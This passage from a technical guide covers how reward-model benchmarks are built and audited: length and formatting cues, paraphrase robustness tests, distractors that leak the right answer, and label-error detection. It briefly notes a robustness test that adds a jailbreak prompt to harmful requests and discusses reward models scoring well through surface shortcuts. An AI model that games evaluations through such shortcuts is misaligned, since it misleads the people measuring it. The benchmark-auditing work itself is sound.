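4. It repeats the test on the other 30% and drops every pattern that fails there.

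The repetition and a statistical correction in step 3 guard against chance results. If 95 patterns were unrelated to the label, about five would pass a single uncorrected test at the usual 5% level.

The odds ratio measures the strength of a pattern. Suppose 90% of distractors and 60% of gold answers have more than 300 words. The odds that a distractor is this long are 90 to 10, or 9, and the odds for a gold answer are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The odds ratio is 9 divided by 1.5, which is 6. An odds ratio of 1 means no connection, and a pattern counts only if its odds ratio is at least 1.5.

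Ravuru and Srivastava ran the search separately on each subset of RewardBench 2. The table shows some of what they found.

| Subset | Significant patterns | Example | More common in | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 163 | More than 300 words | Distractors | 6.4 |
| | | More than three bullet points | Distractors | 6.1 |
| Safety | 61 | Refuses a request for personal information | Gold answers | 161 |
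| | | "Sorry" or "apologies" | Gold answers | 25.5 |
| Mathematics | 4 | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Gold answers | 22.7 |
| Factuality | 3 | Markdown section headings | Gold answers | 2.8 |
| Ties (several good answers) | 195 | Much longer than the prompt | Distractors | 2.0 |
| Precise instruction following | 0 | – | – | – |

Many of the patterns overlap, so there are fewer separate cues than patterns. In the focus subset, for example, "more than 300 words" and "more than 350 words" count as two patterns.

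The length cue in that subset is substantial. Ravuru and Srivastava report that 82% of the answers with more than 300 words are distractors. That is only seven percentage points above the share of distractors among all answers in the subset, which is 75%. Together with the odds ratio, however, it implies that about 90% of distractors and 60% of gold answers have more than 300 words, close to the proportions in the example above. If the lengths within an item were independent, a rule that picks at random among the answers with 300 words or fewer, or among all four if there are none, would get about 45% of items right, compared with 25% for guessing. A reward model that favours long answers would lose points on this subset even if it understood the prompts perfectly.

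A person has to look at each pattern before anyone acts on it, because some of the patterns are not really cues. When a prompt asks for someone's personal information, refusing is what makes the answer right, so refusals are naturally more common among the gold answers. A reward model could still do well by favouring every apology. A builder can prevent this by adding prompts that only sound dangerous, as RM-Bench does, so that refusing is sometimes wrong. The exact figure of 161 means little, because almost none of the distractors match the pattern and one or two more matches would change it greatly. In the ties subset, the names of the houses in *Harry Potter* are a significant pattern, presumably because they are the right answers to a question about them.

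The phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" in the mathematics subset could be an authorship cue. Several models wrote the answers there, and one of the better ones may tend to begin that way.

The search also misses cues that are hard to express as a line of code, such as tone or topic. It found no patterns in the instruction-following subset, which Ravuru and Srivastava say could mean either that the subset has no cues or that their method cannot express them.

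### A pattern in the data may go unused

An odds ratio describes a pattern in the benchmark, but a judge may not use that pattern. To test whether a system does, Ravuru and Srivastava remove the pattern from an example while preserving the correct label, then measure how the system's output changes. GPT-4o makes the edit and Qwen3-32B checks it. A human reviewer audited 100 accepted edits and found that 94 preserved the correct label.

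They did this for language inference, not for RewardBench 2. After finding ten patterns in the MNLI dataset, they tested two models trained on it. BERT relied on nine of the patterns and RoBERTa, a later model, on only six. Neither seemed to use the pattern with the highest odds ratio (10), in which the premise contains a word like "always" and the hypothesis one like "never". This is weak evidence, though, because they had only 27 usable examples for that pattern.

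The edits can also miss a pattern that a model uses. Ravuru and Srivastava tested 13 patterns made up of words such as "brilliant" and "terrible" in two collections of film reviews, and removing them hardly changed BERT's predictions. They take this as evidence that BERT does not depend on these words as shortcuts, but the predictions may also have held because the rest of a review usually makes the opinion clear. Similarly, removing one of several cues that point the same way in an answer may change nothing.

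For RewardBench 2, the search shows which shortcuts are available but not which reward models use them. The same editing method could also test this, by shortening the long distractors in the focus subset without changing what they answer and checking whether the reward models' choices change.

### Changing the wording but not the meaning

Instead of removing one known pattern, a builder can change the wording of the whole set and see whether scores hold up. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, applied 28 transformations to RewardBench. Each was meant to preserve the meaning, or at least to leave the better answer better. They fall into three groups:

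- **Fixed templates**, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the text, adding spaces around punctuation, or appending "and true is true" several times.
- **Natural variation**, such as paraphrases, typing errors, and translation into Spanish and back.
- **Changes for one subject**, such as renaming the variables in a program or adding a well-known jailbreak prompt to a harmful request.

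The researchers tested ten of the top reward models on RewardBench from late 2024, three of which compare the two answers like a judge. All ten lost accuracy, and some fell below chance on some transformations. Of the seven that score each answer separately, the one with the highest original accuracy lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations.

One of Wu and colleagues' transformations exposed a formatting cue in RewardBench's mathematics items, where every gold answer puts its final result in a box and every distractor puts it under the heading "Answer". When they swapped the two formats without changing the solutions, accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%. A reward model that relied only on the format would have dropped from 100% to 0%, so the models were also using other information. If the format helps in one version as much as it hurts in the other, the average of about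 84% is a rough estimate of accuracy without this cue. Other cues remain in both versions, including the difference between human and machine solutions.

Most of the other transformations show less about the benchmark. One puts the comment "bad" after every line of a correct program and "good" after every line of a wrong one. A reward model misled by these comments has a weakness, but RewardBench never contained them, so the model's original score did not depend on them. Another transformation encodes the prompt by shifting each letter 13 places in the alphabet, which also tests whether the model can decode it. Swapping a feature between the two answers or paraphrasing both answers is more informative for finding cues.

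Wu and colleagues also trained two reward models, one in the ordinary way and one that was also trained to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. The table shows both models' accuracy on RewardBench's categories before and after the transformations.

| Category | Ordinary, original (%) | Ordinary, transformed (%) | Paraphrase-trained, original (%) | Paraphrase-trained, transformed (%) |
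|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Harder chat | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

Paraphrasing alone lowered the ordinary model's score by 5 to 12 points, depending on the category. The ordinary model scored higher than the paraphrase-trained model in every category of the original benchmark, but after the transformations it led only in safety. The researchers then used both models to choose among a language model's answers and had Llama 3 70B compare the chosen answers. The paraphrase-trained model's choices won more often, in up to 59% of comparisons, so by that measure the original benchmark had ranked the two models in the wrong order.

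Ma and colleagues got a more reassuring result when they paraphrased all the answers in Personalized RewardBench. The accuracy of six reward models changed by between −2.1 and +0.8 points, within the margin of error of about 3 points. This suggests the models were not relying on particular phrases. But the scores before paraphrasing differ by up to 6.5 points from the same models' scores in the paper's main results, so the small changes may be weak evidence.

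A paraphrase can also leave a cue in place. If the longer answer in a pair is still longer after paraphrasing, preferring the shorter answer works as well as before. Ma and colleagues show that the two answers in a pair share fewer words after paraphrasing, but this doesn't establish that style no longer predicts the label. Retraining the style classifiers on the paraphrased answers would check this more directly.

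Someone needs to check at least a sample of the rewritten pairs, because accuracy could also drop if the rewriting changed the labels.

### What to do when a test finds a cue

Suppose a builder has 1,000 pairs, and the distractor is the longer answer in 700 of them. The rule "choose the shorter answer" then scores 70% without any reading. The 95% confidence interval is

0.7 ± 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1000)

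or about 67% to 73%. Since 50% is far outside this range, the imbalance isn't an accident of sampling. By the formula in the previous section, a judge that knows 40% of the answers and follows this rule on the rest would score 82% instead of 70%.

Smaller sets can hide such cues. If the rule scored 55% on 1,000 pairs, the interval would be 52% to 58%, still above chance. On 100 pairs it would be 45% to 65%, so the builder couldn't tell whether there was a cue. A score well below 50% is just as much of a warning, because the rule can be reversed.

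The builder should first find the source of the imbalance. It may be concentrated in one subject, or in the pairs from a single prompt that tends to produce wordy distractors. If a prompt is the source, the best repair is to correct it, rewrite those distractors with a length limit, and check that they are still wrong.

If rewriting is impractical, the builder can remove 400 of the 700 pairs at random. The gold answer is then longer in half of the remaining 600 pairs, so the rule scores 50%. But this balances only which answer is longer, not by how much. Suppose the distractor is 5 words longer in half the pairs and the gold answer is 50 words longer in the other half. A system could then get every pair right by choosing the longer answer when the gap is large and the shorter one when it is small. To prevent this, the builder has to balance pairs with small gaps and pairs with large gaps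 separately.

A third option is to keep all the pairs and change the scoring. The builder reports accuracy separately on the 700 pairs and the 300 pairs, then averages the two figures with equal weight. A system that always picks the shorter answer gets 100% and 0%, for an average of 50%. A judge that gets 90% and 70% averages 80%, compared with 84% accuracy over all 1,000 pairs. The 20-point gap between the groups suggests that length affects the judge's choices, though the groups may also differ in difficulty.

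All the tests need to be rerun after any repair, because removing one cue may introduce another. For example, distractors written to a strict word limit to remove a length cue may end abruptly or leave out steps. The classifier should be trained on some pairs and tested on others, as in Personalized RewardBench.

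## Wrong answers that contain the right one

When two answers match in style, a judge has to look for the error, but sometimes the answer meant to be wrong doesn't contain one. A language model asked for a wrong answer may write a correct one, or write a wrong one and then add the correct result. Both are cases of answer leakage. A judge that prefers such an answer can be marked wrong without having made a mistake.

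### Six forms of leakage

The table shows five forms using the train question, whose gold answer is 20 m/s, and a sixth using a question with several good answers.

| Form | Distractor | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Gold answer word for word | "The average speed is 20 m/s." | Replace the distractor |
| Equivalent answer | "The average speed is 72 km/h." | Replace it, unless the unit is part of the test |
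| Both options | "The average speed is either 20 m/s or 25 m/s." | Delete the correct option |
| Error, then correction | "Dividing by 2 hours gives 25 m/s. But the trip took 2.5 hours, so it is 20 m/s." | Cut the correction |
| Faulty reasoning, correct result | "180 ÷ 2.5 = 70 km/h. Dividing by 3.5 gives 20 m/s." | Keep it only if the benchmark tests reasoning |
| Another valid answer | "Green", when the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow and the gold answer is "red" | Relabel it as correct |

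Some of these remedies depend on what the benchmark is for. For example, a question might ask for a speed in metres per second, and a response might give 72 km/h instead of 20 m/s. The two speeds are equal, so a test of mathematical correctness should count the response as right. A test of instruction following can keep it as a distractor because it ignores the requested unit.

An answer that offers both 20 and 25 m/s is worse than one that commits to 20, so labeling it wrong is defensible. But a judge can reject it for being indecisive, without doing the division. Deleting "either 20 m/s or" turns it into an ordinary wrong answer. Most benchmarks grade the final result, and the self-correcting answer ends with the right one, so the builder has to cut it off after 25 m/s and check its length again. A solution that works out 20 m/s but concludes with 25 is wrong by the same rule and can stay.

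In the fifth row, two mistakes cancel out. A benchmark that grades only final answers should label this solution correct, although it would be a good distractor in a test of reasoning. Such solutions are common when a model can guess. In *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how often two small models chose the right option after flawed reasoning on multiple-choice questions used for training. This happened in 24% of responses with two options and 9.5% with ten.

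Questions with several valid answers need different remedies depending on whether the answers are compatible. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, give an example of each kind. "Where is the Colosseum?" can be answered with Rome, Italy or Europe, which are all true at once. "What is the capital of Georgia?" can be answered with Tbilisi or Atlanta, which conflict because each assumes a different Georgia. "Italy" is a poor distractor for the first question because it is also correct, just less specific than "Rome". "Atlanta" becomes a good distractor for the second question once the wording specifies the country of Georgia.

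### Why models write correct "wrong" answers

Guo and colleagues had a language model write new wrong options for 5,000 medical exam questions, in seven rounds per question. The prompt included the correct answer and warned in capitals that no wrong option could be identical or similar to it. The model still wrote 652 options that meant the same as the correct answer, across 222 questions (4.4%). Only four repeated it word for word. Others were medical synonyms, such as "thiamine" for vitamin B1.

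Showing the writer the gold answer helps it match the form, but the smallest change to a correct answer often leaves its meaning intact. If the gold answer is withheld, the writer may solve the question and give the correct result despite the instructions. It may also fail to come up with a convincing error. *SuperGPQA* (2025), which covers 285 graduate subjects, reports that even strong models of the time struggled to write suitable wrong options for questions asking which statement is correct. This is probably because any true statement on the subject could be a right answer.

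Selecting distractors for difficulty makes leakage more likely. Guo and colleagues kept a new distractor if it accounted for a larger share of a model's wrong choices than the one it replaced. If the gold answer is "vitamin B1" and a distractor is "thiamine", a model that knows the answer will sometimes choose "thiamine", and nearly all its apparent mistakes will be that choice, so the distractor would score well on this measure. The researchers therefore checked whether candidates were equivalent to the gold answer and replaced those that were.

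### Filters that run as programs

The simplest filter searches each distractor for the text of the gold answer. On the train question, it would miss "72 km/h" and "20 metres per second", and it would wrongly flag "120 m/s", which contains the characters "20 m/s". Matching only complete numbers in the final answer prevents the false alarm but still misses the other two. In Guo and colleagues' data, an exact match would have caught four of the 652 leaks.

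A better program converts units and simplifies expressions before comparing them, so that 72 × 1000 / 3600 matches 20 and 1/2 matches 0.5. Yan and colleagues tested one widely used program of this type, math-verify, on 2,000 answers, half of them correct. It was right on 83.6% of the numerical answers and 72% of the algebraic expressions, but on only 19.4% of the multiple-choice answers and 8.6% of the free text. Calling every answer wrong would have scored 50%, so the two low figures probably include many answers for which the program gave no usable verdict.

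Numerical checks also need some tolerance for rounding. Malik and colleagues found that differences in rounding and units made exact matching unreliable for the mathematics answers in RewardBench 2. But this tolerance can remove good distractors. A solution that divides 72 by 3.5 instead of 3.6 gets 20.6 m/s instead of 20 m/s, and a program with a 5% tolerance would accept that as correct.

For code, the builder can run each distractor on unit tests, which are inputs with known outputs, and drop it if it passes them all. But this filter also drops wrong programs whose errors the tests miss. The program in RM-Bench that wrongly rounds 14.5 to 14 would pass any set of tests without a number of that kind, so the builder would discard a distractor with a real, subtle error.

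Programs can check some written instructions too. For 160 items in RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues added a requirement to the prompt, such as answering without the letter u, and used a program to check which answers met it. But an answer that breaks the requirement might still be better overall. To make this less likely, they took all four answers to a prompt from the same model and removed the requirements that most damaged the writing.

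### Asking a model whether two answers agree

A program misses most equivalent answers written in prose, so the next step is to give a language model the question, the gold answer and the distractor, and ask whether the two answers agree. Models do this fairly well. The best that Yan and colleagues tested, Qwen3-32B, was right on 95.8% of their 2,000 answers. Seeing the gold answer raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy from 74% to 90%.

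The wording of the prompt affects which borderline cases are kept as wrong answers. Guo and colleagues tell the model to call two answers different "if there is ANY difference in meaning, specificity, certainty, or scope". This helps avoid removing sound distractors, but a model that follows it literally would treat "roughly 20 m/s" as different from "20 m/s" and leave it in as a wrong answer. Their count of 652 leaks may therefore be too low.

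*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) used a much broader rule, with a prompt that rejects any distractor that includes, implies or paraphrases the correct answer, or that could be a valid alternative. Filtering removed 2.7% of the data. The distractors are misleading passages added to a question, so the rate could be quite different for answers that a judge compares.

A prompt written for grading can work badly as a leakage filter. One such prompt, in *Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents* (2026), accepts an answer that includes the correct one if it "does not contain conflicting information". An answer that offers both 20 and 25 m/s would therefore count as wrong and stay in the benchmark. The grading prompt in *AbstentionBench* (2025) tells the model to output "incorrect" in unclear cases. This is cautious when grading, but in a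 leakage filter it keeps every doubtful distractor.

A leakage filter needs a separate verdict for doubtful cases, so that a person can read them. It also helps to state what counts as equivalent. The grading prompt in *MUDDLE* (2026), for example, has explicit rules for numbers, units and the order of lists. For the train question, a builder might write:

> Below are a question, its correct answer and a second answer. First, write down the second answer's final result. Then reply SAME if it equals the correct answer after converting units, BOTH if it offers the correct answer alongside another, DIFFERENT if it is wrong, or UNCLEAR if you cannot tell. Do not treat a small numerical error as rounding.

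Even with a good prompt, the model may wrongly report that a distractor contains the gold answer. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a judge that had to identify which of ten points an answer covered. It was right about nine, but it marked the answer as mentioning an expansion valve when the answer only referred to expansion in another context. A filter that made this mistake would drop a sound distractor.

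The opposite mistake occurs when the model disagrees with the gold answer. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct answers in four question sets with wrong ones, then asked 13 models whether other answers matched these replacements. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The models often rejected an answer that clearly matched the reference they were given. A leakage filter could fail in the same way on hard questions, when the gold answer is right but the checking model would have answered differently. It might then miss even an exact copy of the gold answer, so the simple text search is worth running as well.

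### Several models, then people

Using several models guards against the quirks of any one of them, but their disagreements are hard to interpret. Yan and colleagues collected 1,000 answers on which five strong models had split three to two over correctness. Human annotators found 709 wrong and 291 right. If these answers had all been distractors, dropping them would have removed 709 sound distractors along with 291 leaks. Another model would not have helped much, since GPT-4o judged 72.6% of the answers correctly and calling them all wrong would have scored 70.9%.

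Unanimous verdicts can also mislead. *SuperGPQA* treats a question as highly suspicious if several models choose the same supposedly wrong option. That option may be correct, but the researchers also found that models had often memorised wrong solutions from exercise websites. Peng and colleagues' lower limit uses the same kind of evidence, since it drops a distractor if too few verdicts go against it.

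Human review takes the most time, and the reviewers need to know the subject. The students who helped to build *SuperGPQA* were often wrong about machine-written distractors, and experts spent more than 30 minutes reviewing each question. At that rate, checking 1,000 items would take over 500 hours. Some builders also divide the work among different people. *MMAR* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of questions about audio, used different people to write, correct and review each question, and dropped any that failed more than two rounds of inspection.

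Benchmark builders also have to decide how many reviewers must object before a distractor is removed. In *QASC* (2019), a set of science questions, three people marked every option that could be a valid answer, and one vote was enough to remove a distractor. Suppose each reviewer notices 80% of leaks and wrongly objects to 5% of sound distractors, independently of the others. The one-vote rule then catches 99% of leaks but removes 14% of sound distractors. Requiring two votes catches 90% of leaks and removes less than 1% of sound distractors.

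The reviewers also need a standard for calling something wrong. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a benchmark based on papers about the Arctic, keeps a distractor only if specific evidence in the source paper contradicts it, because a claim the paper doesn't mention could still be true. The check also rejects any distractor that a reasonable reading of the paper would support. The model that wrote the distractors takes no part in the check.

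A distractor that is certainly wrong can still reveal the right answer. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes legal questions for which Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the distractors and a second model verified that each was definitely wrong. Sonnet then picked the right option 38% of the time without seeing the question, compared with 27% when people had written the distractors for the same 113 questions. The margins of error overlap, but the difference is a reason to test for correctness cues after filtering for leaks.

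### What the remaining leaks do to the score

Suppose a builder has 1,000 pairs, and the distractor leaks in 100 of them. A filter catches 80 of the leaks and wrongly drops 45 of the 900 sound pairs. That leaves 875 pairs, of which 20 (2.3%) leak. If both answers in those 20 pairs are equally good, a perfect judge has to guess and will win about half of them. Its expected score is

(855 + 10) / 875 = 98.9%

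Without the filter, the ceiling would have been (900 + 50) / 1,000, or 95%. In general, if a share L of the pairs leak, the ceiling is 1 − L/2. A judge that scores 97% on the filtered set can therefore gain only about two more points. The ceiling is lower for a judge that must choose the gold answer in both orders.

Leakage does more damage when items have several distractors, since one leak is enough to spoil an item. If each distractor independently has a 2% chance of being fully correct, a perfect reward model that breaks ties at random scores 99% on pairs, 97% on items with three distractors and 91% on items with nine. A builder who adds distractors to lower the chance level therefore also needs a better filter.

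To calculate these figures, the builder needs to know how many leaks remain, which requires reading some of the items that passed. In the example, a random sample of 200 from the 875 would contain about four or five leaks. If a reviewer finds none in 200, the true share of leaks is probably below 1.5%.

### Strict filters remove the subtlest errors

The 45 sound pairs lost in the example are unlikely to be random. A filter is most likely to misclassify a distractor as correct when the distractor's error is hard to see, and such distractors are the best at separating strong judges.

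Suppose 600 of the 900 sound distractors have obvious errors and 300 have subtle ones. A stricter filter drops 3% of the obvious ones and half of the subtle ones, leaving 582 and 150. The table shows how this affects two judges.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on obvious errors (%) | 99 | 97 |
| Accuracy on subtle errors (%) | 80 | 86 |
| Score before filtering (%) | 92.7 | 93.3 |
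| Score after filtering (%) | 95.1 | 94.7 |

Both scores rise although neither judge has improved, and the judge that is worse at finding subtle errors now ranks first. The rejection rate alone doesn't show this, because it counts leaks and sound distractors together.

It is safer to review the pairs the filter flags than to rely on the filter alone. In the first example, the filter flagged 125 pairs. At half an hour each, an expert could review them all in about 63 hours and put the 45 sound ones back. When the review confirms a leak, the question can be kept by writing a new distractor, which has to go through the same filter and the style tests.

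### Scoring several valid answers

Some questions are worth keeping because they have several right answers. RewardBench 2 has 102 of them in a separate set called Ties, including the one about colours of the rainbow. Every valid answer in this set counts as correct. Malik and colleagues wrote the questions by hand with help from AI models.

The score for Ties combines two tests. The first is whether every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one. The second is whether the gap between the correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. If c_max and c_min are the highest and lowest scores of the correct answers, and w_max is the highest score of a wrong one, the two conditions are

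c_min > w_max

c_min − w_max > c_max − c_min

The table applies them to two invented reward models.

| Answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Green | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Violet | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Brown (wrong) | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Gap between correct and wrong | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| Spread among correct answers | 0.4 | 2.5 |

Both models pass the first test, but only A passes the second. Model B's score gap between red and violet is far larger than its gap between violet and brown, so training with it would push a language model towards answering "red" every time. The second test works whatever scale a reward model uses, because it compares two differences on the same prompt.

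On an item with seven correct colours and three wrong ones, random scores rank every correct answer above every wrong one once in 120 tries on average. According to the Allen Institute for AI's instructions for running the benchmark, some prompts have more than 20 answers, so AI judges have to rate each one separately instead of picking the best. Malik and colleagues observed that judges often give several answers the same rating. On Ties, equal ratings among the correct answers do no harm, but the judge fails the first test if a wrong answer gets the same rating too.

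Systems with similar overall results can have very different Ties scores. In Malik and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 75.4% overall and scored 67.2% on Ties, while their own reward model based on Llama 3.1 70B averaged 76.1% overall and scored 88.3% on Ties. Training data also made a large difference for some models. The best reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B scored 62.4% on Ties after training on one preference collection, 56.0% after training on another, and 87.6% after training on both. The overall score is a plain average of the six domains, so each Ties question counts nearly five times as much as one of the 495 Focus questions.

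## Wrong labels and benchmarks that models have already seen

A benchmark label can be wrong because the distractor contains the right answer, or because the gold answer is wrong or no better than the distractor. A system that judges well then loses points it deserves. If a benchmark's items were in a reward model's training data, the model can gain points without judging the answers. Audits of published benchmarks have found signs of both problems.

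### How a wrong label shows up in the results

Reading 20,986 items by hand would take years, so Land and Bikel looked for label errors in the pattern of models' answers. Their 114 models date from 2023 to 2026 and include six reward models. The items come from RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench, JudgeBench and three multiple-choice tests of science and mathematics. Stronger models are better at finding the true answer, so they should match a correct label more often than weaker models do, and a wrong label less often.

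Suppose 30 hypothetical models choose between two answers to the train question, 20 m/s and 25 m/s. The table shows how many choose the gold answer when the label is right and when someone has mislabelled 25 m/s as gold.

| Models | Gold answer is 20 m/s | Gold answer is 25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 10 weak | 5 | 5 |
| 10 average | 8 | 2 |
| 10 strong | 10 | 0 |

The total alone would not reveal the mistake, because a very hard item could also get seven matches out of 30. In that case, though, most of the seven would be strong models.

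To measure the pattern, Land and Bikel use the four-parameter version of the item response formula:

P(match) = c + (d − c) / [1 + exp(−a(θ − b))]

As before, θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. The floor, c, is the chance that a very weak model matches the label, and the ceiling, d, is the chance that a very strong one does. The simplified formula in the section on easy questions fixed c at 0.5 and d at 1, but here both can take any value from 0 to 1.

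The abilities have to come first, and wrong labels could distort them. Land and Bikel therefore estimated them from 16,300 items on which the models that did well on the rest of the subset also tended to match the label. They then held the abilities fixed and fitted a curve to each of 19,164 items separately. (They had dropped the others because the models' answers were tied, invalid or all the same.)

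A low ceiling suggests a wrong label, but it is a poor way to rank suspects. The fitted ceiling was almost exactly 1 for 12,357 items and almost exactly 0 for 151, so it says little about which of those are worst. The fitting program can also settle on a misleading solution, as it did for a mislabelled item in RewardBench 2 whose ceiling came out at 0.73. So Land and Bikel fitted every item twice more, once with d forced to 1 and once with d forced to 0, and compared the results:

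Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1)

Here ℓ is the average log-likelihood, which is closer to zero when the curve better predicts what each model did. As ability increases, the curve can only rise or stay flat when d = 1, and can only fall or stay flat when d = 0. A positive Δℓ means the falling curve fits better.

In the mislabelled version of the train item, a falling curve can pass through 50%, 20% and 0%, which gives ℓ = −0.398. The best-fitting rising curve is a flat line at 7/30, or 23%, which gives ℓ = −0.543. Δℓ is therefore +0.145. For the correctly labelled version, the two ℓ values are swapped and Δℓ is −0.145. The real item on Japanese business etiquette, whose gold answer is that women take the lead in meetings, scored +0.158.

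### How far to trust a flag

Δℓ was positive for 874 items, or 5% of those fitted. To check these flags, Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 read the items along with arguments from models on both sides, and class each label as correct, wrong or subjective. It classed the labels of 81% of the flagged items as wrong or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. Among the 200 items with the highest Δℓ, excluding subjective ones, 95% had wrong labels.

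The method seems to have missed around two in five of the doubtful items. Three per cent of the 18,290 unflagged items is about 550, compared with roughly 710 doubtful items among the flagged ones.

A builder can get most of the benefit from a simpler calculation. Ranking items by how often the ten strongest models reject the gold answer gave 91.5% precision in the top 200, compared with 73.5% when all 114 models counted equally. The item response method also needs a fairly large panel. Its precision in the top 100 was 98% with all 114 models, 90% with 29 and 71% with seven. With seven models, simple disagreement did slightly better.

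These precision figures depend on the verdicts of GPT-5.4, which is itself a strong language model and may share the panel's preferences. Removing it from the panel hardly changed the ranking, but that doesn't rule out preferences common to all strong models. Land and Bikel also read the items with Δℓ above 0.05 themselves, except those in GPQA, a set of expert-written science questions. They found that GPT-5.4 sometimes accepted labels they would have called subjective. In one RewardBench 2 item, the answer had to include ten palindromes of at least five letters. The gold answer has seven valid ones and a distractor has eight, so no answer meets the requirement. GPT-5.4 accepted the label, apparently because it relied on other models' wrong counts.

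A flagged item may still be labelled correctly. If weak models guess and strong models all choose the same clever distractor, the results look exactly as they would if the item were mislabelled. Land and Bikel treated GPQA's labels as correct, because people without expertise in the subject cannot reliably check them, and their method still flagged six of its 165 items. Two expert validators had to answer each of these questions correctly, so at least some of the six labels are probably sound. Someone should read flagged items before they are deleted, because a distractor that fools every current model is what the builder of a hard benchmark hopes to write, and automatic deletion would throw away some of the best items.

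### Which labelling rules draw the most flags

The share of flagged items varies widely with the rule that decided which answer was gold.

| Subset | Why the gold answer is gold | Flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench chat, hard | The other answer has a planted error; gold is short, distractor is formatted | 32 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | A program finds that it meets a stated requirement | 21 |
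| RM-Bench chat, easy | The other answer has a planted error; gold is formatted, distractor is short | 15 |
| JudgeBench, knowledge | It matches the answer key of an existing test | 14 |
| RewardBench, chat | It comes from the model that wins more comparisons overall | 13 |
| RM-Bench, code | It passes unit tests | 10–12 |
| RewardBench 2, factuality | Two language models agree that it is accurate | 10 |
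| RewardBench 2, focus | It answers the original prompt and the others answer altered ones | 10 |
| RewardBench 2, mathematics | It matches the most common answer, and people checked it | 9 |
| RM-Bench, mathematics | It matches a known answer | 1–3 |
| RewardBench, reasoning | It is a reference solution or a program without the planted bug | under 1 |

The easy and hard chat sets in RM-Bench use the same planted errors, so the difference between 15% and 32% comes from style. This may reflect a bias in strong models towards long, formatted answers, but Land and Bikel attribute much of the difference to gold answers that are too short to be useful. For example, when a prompt asks for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays, the short gold answer restates the task in one sentence and contains no code, while the distractor includes a working program.

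Land and Bikel excluded 27 items from the item response fit as uninformative because every generative model rejected the gold answer. When they read these items, they judged 22 to be mislabelled and five subjective. Fifteen of the 27 are hard chat comparisons from RM-Bench. One is a request for a recipe for *tahu gejrot*, an Indonesian tofu dish, where the gold answer describes the dish in one sentence and the distractor gives the ingredients and steps.

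The 21% for precise instructions probably overstates the errors. Some gold answers do meet the requirement best, but most models prefer a more fluent answer that breaks it. A program is better than a language model at checking whether a text avoids a letter. The subset is also small, with 23 flags among 112 items.

Labels are much more reliable for mathematics with known answers, but a weak check against a known result can still let errors through. RM-Bench's code items receive far more flags than the code and mathematics in RewardBench, although both benchmarks took programming problems from the same collection. RewardBench mostly pairs a reference program with a buggy copy, while RM-Bench uses tests to sort GPT-4o's own attempts. If the tests miss a fault, the faulty attempt becomes the gold answer. In one such item, the gold program should return two counts, but because of a quirk of JavaScript,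 it returns only the second.

### Three sources of bad labels

Most of the errors Land and Bikel found come from rules like these, which reward something close to quality instead of quality itself. The label on the Japanese etiquette item comes from GPT-4, which had scored the longer answer higher. A JudgeBench mathematics item asks for the letter of the correct option, written five times. Both answers correctly reach 14, which is option E, but the gold answer omits the letter and the distractor writes it eight times. Neither follows the instruction, so the label is based on a difference in formatting.

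Altered prompts can also produce wrong labels. One RewardBench item, taken from LLMBar, asks why 3D prints come loose from the printing surface and how to prevent it. The distractor was written for a related question, apparently about warping. Because warping and detachment share many causes, its advice on glue, bed temperature and levelling answers the original question better than the gold answer, which recommends using "a smooth printing surface".

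Other errors were already in the source data. One question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is how many apples two neighbours eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The answer is 240, but the reference answer is 150, and a multiple-choice version of the test kept 150 as its gold answer without offering 240. Another problem is to calculate the length of the path that a hawk's prey follows when the hawk drops it. The original problem has the right answer, 209.1 metres, but when it was converted into a ten-option question for MMLU-Pro, the answer key was set to 198.7. JudgeBench used that key and paired an answer of 198.7 with one of 202.7, so both answers in the pair are wrong.

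The pairs in the remaining group have no single best answer. Two slogans for an environmental charity may be equally good. The geometric mean of 8 and −10 is undefined in the real numbers but 4i√5 in the complex numbers, and JudgeBench counts one of these answers as wrong. Other pairs differ only in presentation, including two programs with identical code for measuring the length of a text. Such pairs may do little harm in training data, where errors average out over many examples, as Land and Bikel point out, but in a benchmark each one adds or removes a point.

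### Human labels contain errors too

The labels in those benchmarks come mostly from programs, answer keys and language models. Anthropic's HH-RLHF, an older collection of conversations, uses human preferences about which answer is more helpful or less harmful. It has 160,800 training pairs and 8,552 test pairs. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) audited both sets with a method that compares each pair with similar ones.

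For each pair, the researchers find the 15 pairs with the most similar prompts. A language model, Qwen3.5-9B, estimates the probability of the human choice first with no examples, then after seeing one of these similar pairs with its label. If the example makes the human choice much less likely, the two labels may contradict each other. The researchers also flag pairs where the example makes the choice much more likely, because this tends to happen when the model's first estimate was very low.

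In the test set they flagged 450 pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each one with its most contradictory neighbour and could mark either or both as mislabelled. It confirmed 191 label errors. The flagged pair itself was mislabelled in 31.5% of cases, compared with 18.4% for randomly chosen pairs.

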